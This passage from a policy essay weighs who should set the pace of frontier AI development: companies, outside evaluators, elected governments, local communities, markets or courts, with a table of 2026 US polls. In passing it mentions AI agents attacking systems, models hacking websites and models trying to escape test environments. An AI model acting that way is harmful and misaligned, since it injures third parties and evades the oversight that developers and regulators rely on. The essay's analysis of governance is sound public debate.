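Karpf also doubts that the evaluators inside Anthropic can restrain it. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators, and how much. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply to join them, while one who earns as much will depend on money from people with a stake in the company. The arrangement reminds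 him of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed one of its own warning thresholds, which we would not expect from Arthur Andersen's example. But METR could not force the company to act. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

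### Does a slowdown protect the leader?

Regulatory capture happens when the businesses that a rule is meant to restrain shape it for their own benefit. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that enforce American competition law, suspects AI companies of something similar. In September he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of those that lobby for new regulations while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

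An example shows why people suspect this. Suppose company A is 6 points ahead of company B on a capability scale. A gains 2 points a month and B gains 3, so B will catch up in six months. If a law limits both to 1 point a month, B never catches up. Now suppose the limit applies only to models at least as good as A's present one. B reaches that level in two months, while A gains 2 points, and the gap then stays at 2. Both laws protect A, but A loses two thirds of its lead under the second.

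Amodei replies that Anthropic has long argued for regulation, even when this led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. Anthropic also let in evaluators before any rival was required to. According to a Lawfare article, Amodei has repeatedly insisted that rules should exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. That exemption would help start-ups but not close competitors, which a leader has most reason to fear.

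Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably means to persuade other companies to join, but the assurance also helps his critics, because a suspicious regulator would expect the leading company to propose a slowdown that preserves its advantage.

So far, the timing of Amodei's change of mind fits both sincerity and self-interest. Earlier in 2026 he wrote that the idea of substantially slowing AI was untenable, and he changed his mind in a year when his company was ahead. He says that faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents convinced him, and those were real events that would worry a sincere person. If Anthropic fell behind and still asked for the same limits, self-interest would be a much poorer explanation.

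It would also count in Anthropic's favour if it supported a limit that applied to the leader first, or let an outside body decide when a delay should end. Seeking permission for a private agreement with its rivals while opposing a law that set the same speed limit would count against it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter summary of his article, Karpf (2026) predicts that the industry won't demand harsh penalties for itself, which a company could easily disprove by asking for some.

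In the same newsletter, Karpf says that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "cannot be" aligned. This goes too far, because a company that expected a disaster to end its own profits would have a selfish reason to be careful. A person's motives also don't determine whether the proposal is good.

### Elected governments

There is a good case for letting elected institutions set the pace of a technology that affects everyone. A government can bind every company in its territory, including those that would never volunteer, and voters can remove it if it chooses badly. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, rejected the accord that AI executives signed at the White House and called on Congress to act. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure", she said, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

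Karpf wants governments to make companies liable for what their products do. He argues that if a developer faced strictly enforced penalties whenever its model hacked a website, it would slow itself down to avoid "being fined out of existence". This approach is attractive partly because officials don't need to know the right pace. They only have to make harm expensive, and developers can use their own knowledge to avoid causing it.

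Liability would suit incidents like those of summer 2026, which did limited damage to victims who could sue. It is less suited to catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company worth $1 trillion no more reason to avoid a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one. For dangers of that size, governments would need to act before the harm, for example by requiring models to pass tests before release.

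The main objection to relying on governments is that they have interests of their own and may prefer speed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Anyone who thinks elected governments should set the pace has to accept that this one has the authority to choose a fast one, at least until voters or Congress overrule it, even while campaigning for a different policy. American elections also leave out most of the people American models affect, such as a nurse in Nairobi who uses one every day.

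### The people who live with it

Catholic social teaching offers another answer, the principle of subsidiarity, which Leo's encyclical takes up. Under this principle, a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do itself, but should help when the smaller one can't manage alone. Applied to AI, this would give schools, hospitals, workplaces and towns a share in the decision. They often notice effects that AI companies don't measure. For example, a teacher may find out within a term whether pupils who use a chatbot are still learning to write.

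Communities need some way to make a company listen. Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* criticises Leo for identifying injustices clearly but saying much less about the organised forces able to confront them. Pope Francis tried to strengthen unions and popular movements. He also began a practice of broad consultation, which, according to the article, Leo did not follow in writing the encyclical. The parents at one school can't negotiate with Google, but a large union can sometimes win concessions. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI.

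Even a strong union could not answer the objection that some decisions can't be divided up. In the story Leo tells, Nehemiah gives each family a stretch of Jerusalem's wall to rebuild. The labour can be divided this way, but if one family leaves a gap, an enemy can enter and attack them all. Likewise, a school can wait a year before it buys an AI tutor, but waiting does not protect its computers from a dangerous model that someone trains elsewhere. Subsidiarity allows for this, since it leaves to larger bodies what smaller ones can't do. It therefore supports local control over how fast people adopt AI, and national or international control over how fast developers make frontier models more capable.

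### Competition and customers

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. (SpaceXAI is the successor to Elon Musk's xAI.)

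The subscribers object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that slows down by itself for safety. Their complaint suggests a more general case for letting markets set the pace. If several companies decide separately, the others don't have to follow one that makes a mistake, and a customer who thinks a developer is reckless or too timid can go to another. A single authority might set the wrong pace for everyone, and established companies with large legal departments would have the best chance of influencing it.

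But customers mostly pay for what a model does for them. A small business that rents an AI agent to keep its accounts cares whether they are correct, but has little reason to pay extra for a lower risk that the same model will attack a power station in another country. So competition may reward reliability but neglect the dangers to people who aren't customers. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also fears those dangers. He says AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies control its safety. But striking down such agreements only prevents one bad way of controlling the danger, and the companies would still be under pressure to race.

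### What rivals may agree on

American antitrust law has forbidden agreements in restraint of trade since 1890. It lets a company slow down alone, even if it hopes others will follow, so the subscribers have to prove an agreement. They say the coordination began with the employees' statement in July and mostly took place on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. Endorsing an essay is not obviously a promise to do anything. The employees asked for government help in their July statement, and the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

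A real agreement on pace would be harder to defend in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court answered that nobody could justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition was making them careless would be making a rather similar argument.

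Agreements with a narrower purpose have a better chance. Rivals can share a method for detecting when a model tries to escape its test environment without agreeing on how many models to sell, or when. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao present their own structure for safety talks as a stopgap until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

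The law on agreements between AI companies to slow down remains unsettled. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether such an agreement was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Amodei wants the government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them, though he does not ask for officials to sit in.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private pact on the pace of AI development. Congress could avoid most of this difficulty by setting the pace itself, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement. A law would also be public, so smaller companies and customers could argue about its terms before it took effect.

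### Acting early or knowing more

Whoever decides will face the dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology*: a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what it will do. In 1900 a city could have kept cars off most of its streets without much trouble, but few people foresaw the traffic jams and distant suburbs. A century later these problems were well known, but millions of people could not get to work without a car.

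The dilemma also affects who can decide. Developers have the most power over a model while it is in training, when nobody yet knows what it will do to classrooms or hospital wards. Teachers and nurses find out only after the model has spread and their employers have signed contracts for it. Developers who set the pace alone therefore do so before the most useful evidence exists, but if everyone waits for the people affected to report, there may be little left to decide.

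Collingridge advised people to worry less about forecasting and more about keeping the ability to change course. A hospital that introduces a program to read scans could have its radiologists keep reading some without it, so that it can drop the program if the results are bad. This costs money every year and may look wasteful if nothing goes wrong, but it gives the people who use a system some power over it after they have learned what it does. The advice is less useful for a danger that causes the most harm the first time it appears, because nobody gets the chance to correct the mistake.

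### What the polls can justify

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. A majority favored caution in each, but the pollsters did not all ask the same question.

| Poll | Who answered | What the pollster asked about | Cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% too quickly |
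| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow work on powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
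| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

About a week apart, CBS and Quinnipiac both asked what companies should do, but their totals differ by 22 percentage points. The wording probably explains much of the gap, which is too large for sampling error to explain, since the margins were 2.5 and 3.5 points. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and gave people a reason for stopping and a point at which work could resume. CBS offered neither, and far fewer people said companies should stop. The Fox poll came before the summer's incidents and asked about the use of AI, so people who were tired of chatbots at work could have agreed without having an opinion about frontier training.

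Democrats were more cautious than Republicans in all four polls that reported results by party, but in three of them most Republicans still said AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, by CBS, 41% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats wanted companies to slow down or stop. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps because she fears that China won't.

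These results refute the claim that the American public is demanding faster AI, and they give legislators a good reason to take up the question. But they don't show that slowing down would make AI safer, which depends on what researchers would do with the time. They don't show whether legislators should choose a speed limit, liability or a ban, and they don't give any company a mandate to set the pace on the public's behalf. They also cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population.

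None of the five questions mentions a drawback of slowing down. People might answer differently if a slowdown meant waiting another year for a cancer drug, or if they first heard several experts disagree about the risk. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, 99 citizens, chosen to be representative of the country, spent several weekends hearing evidence and arguing, then made recommendations. A similar assembly on AI could consider how long a delay its members would accept for a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe.
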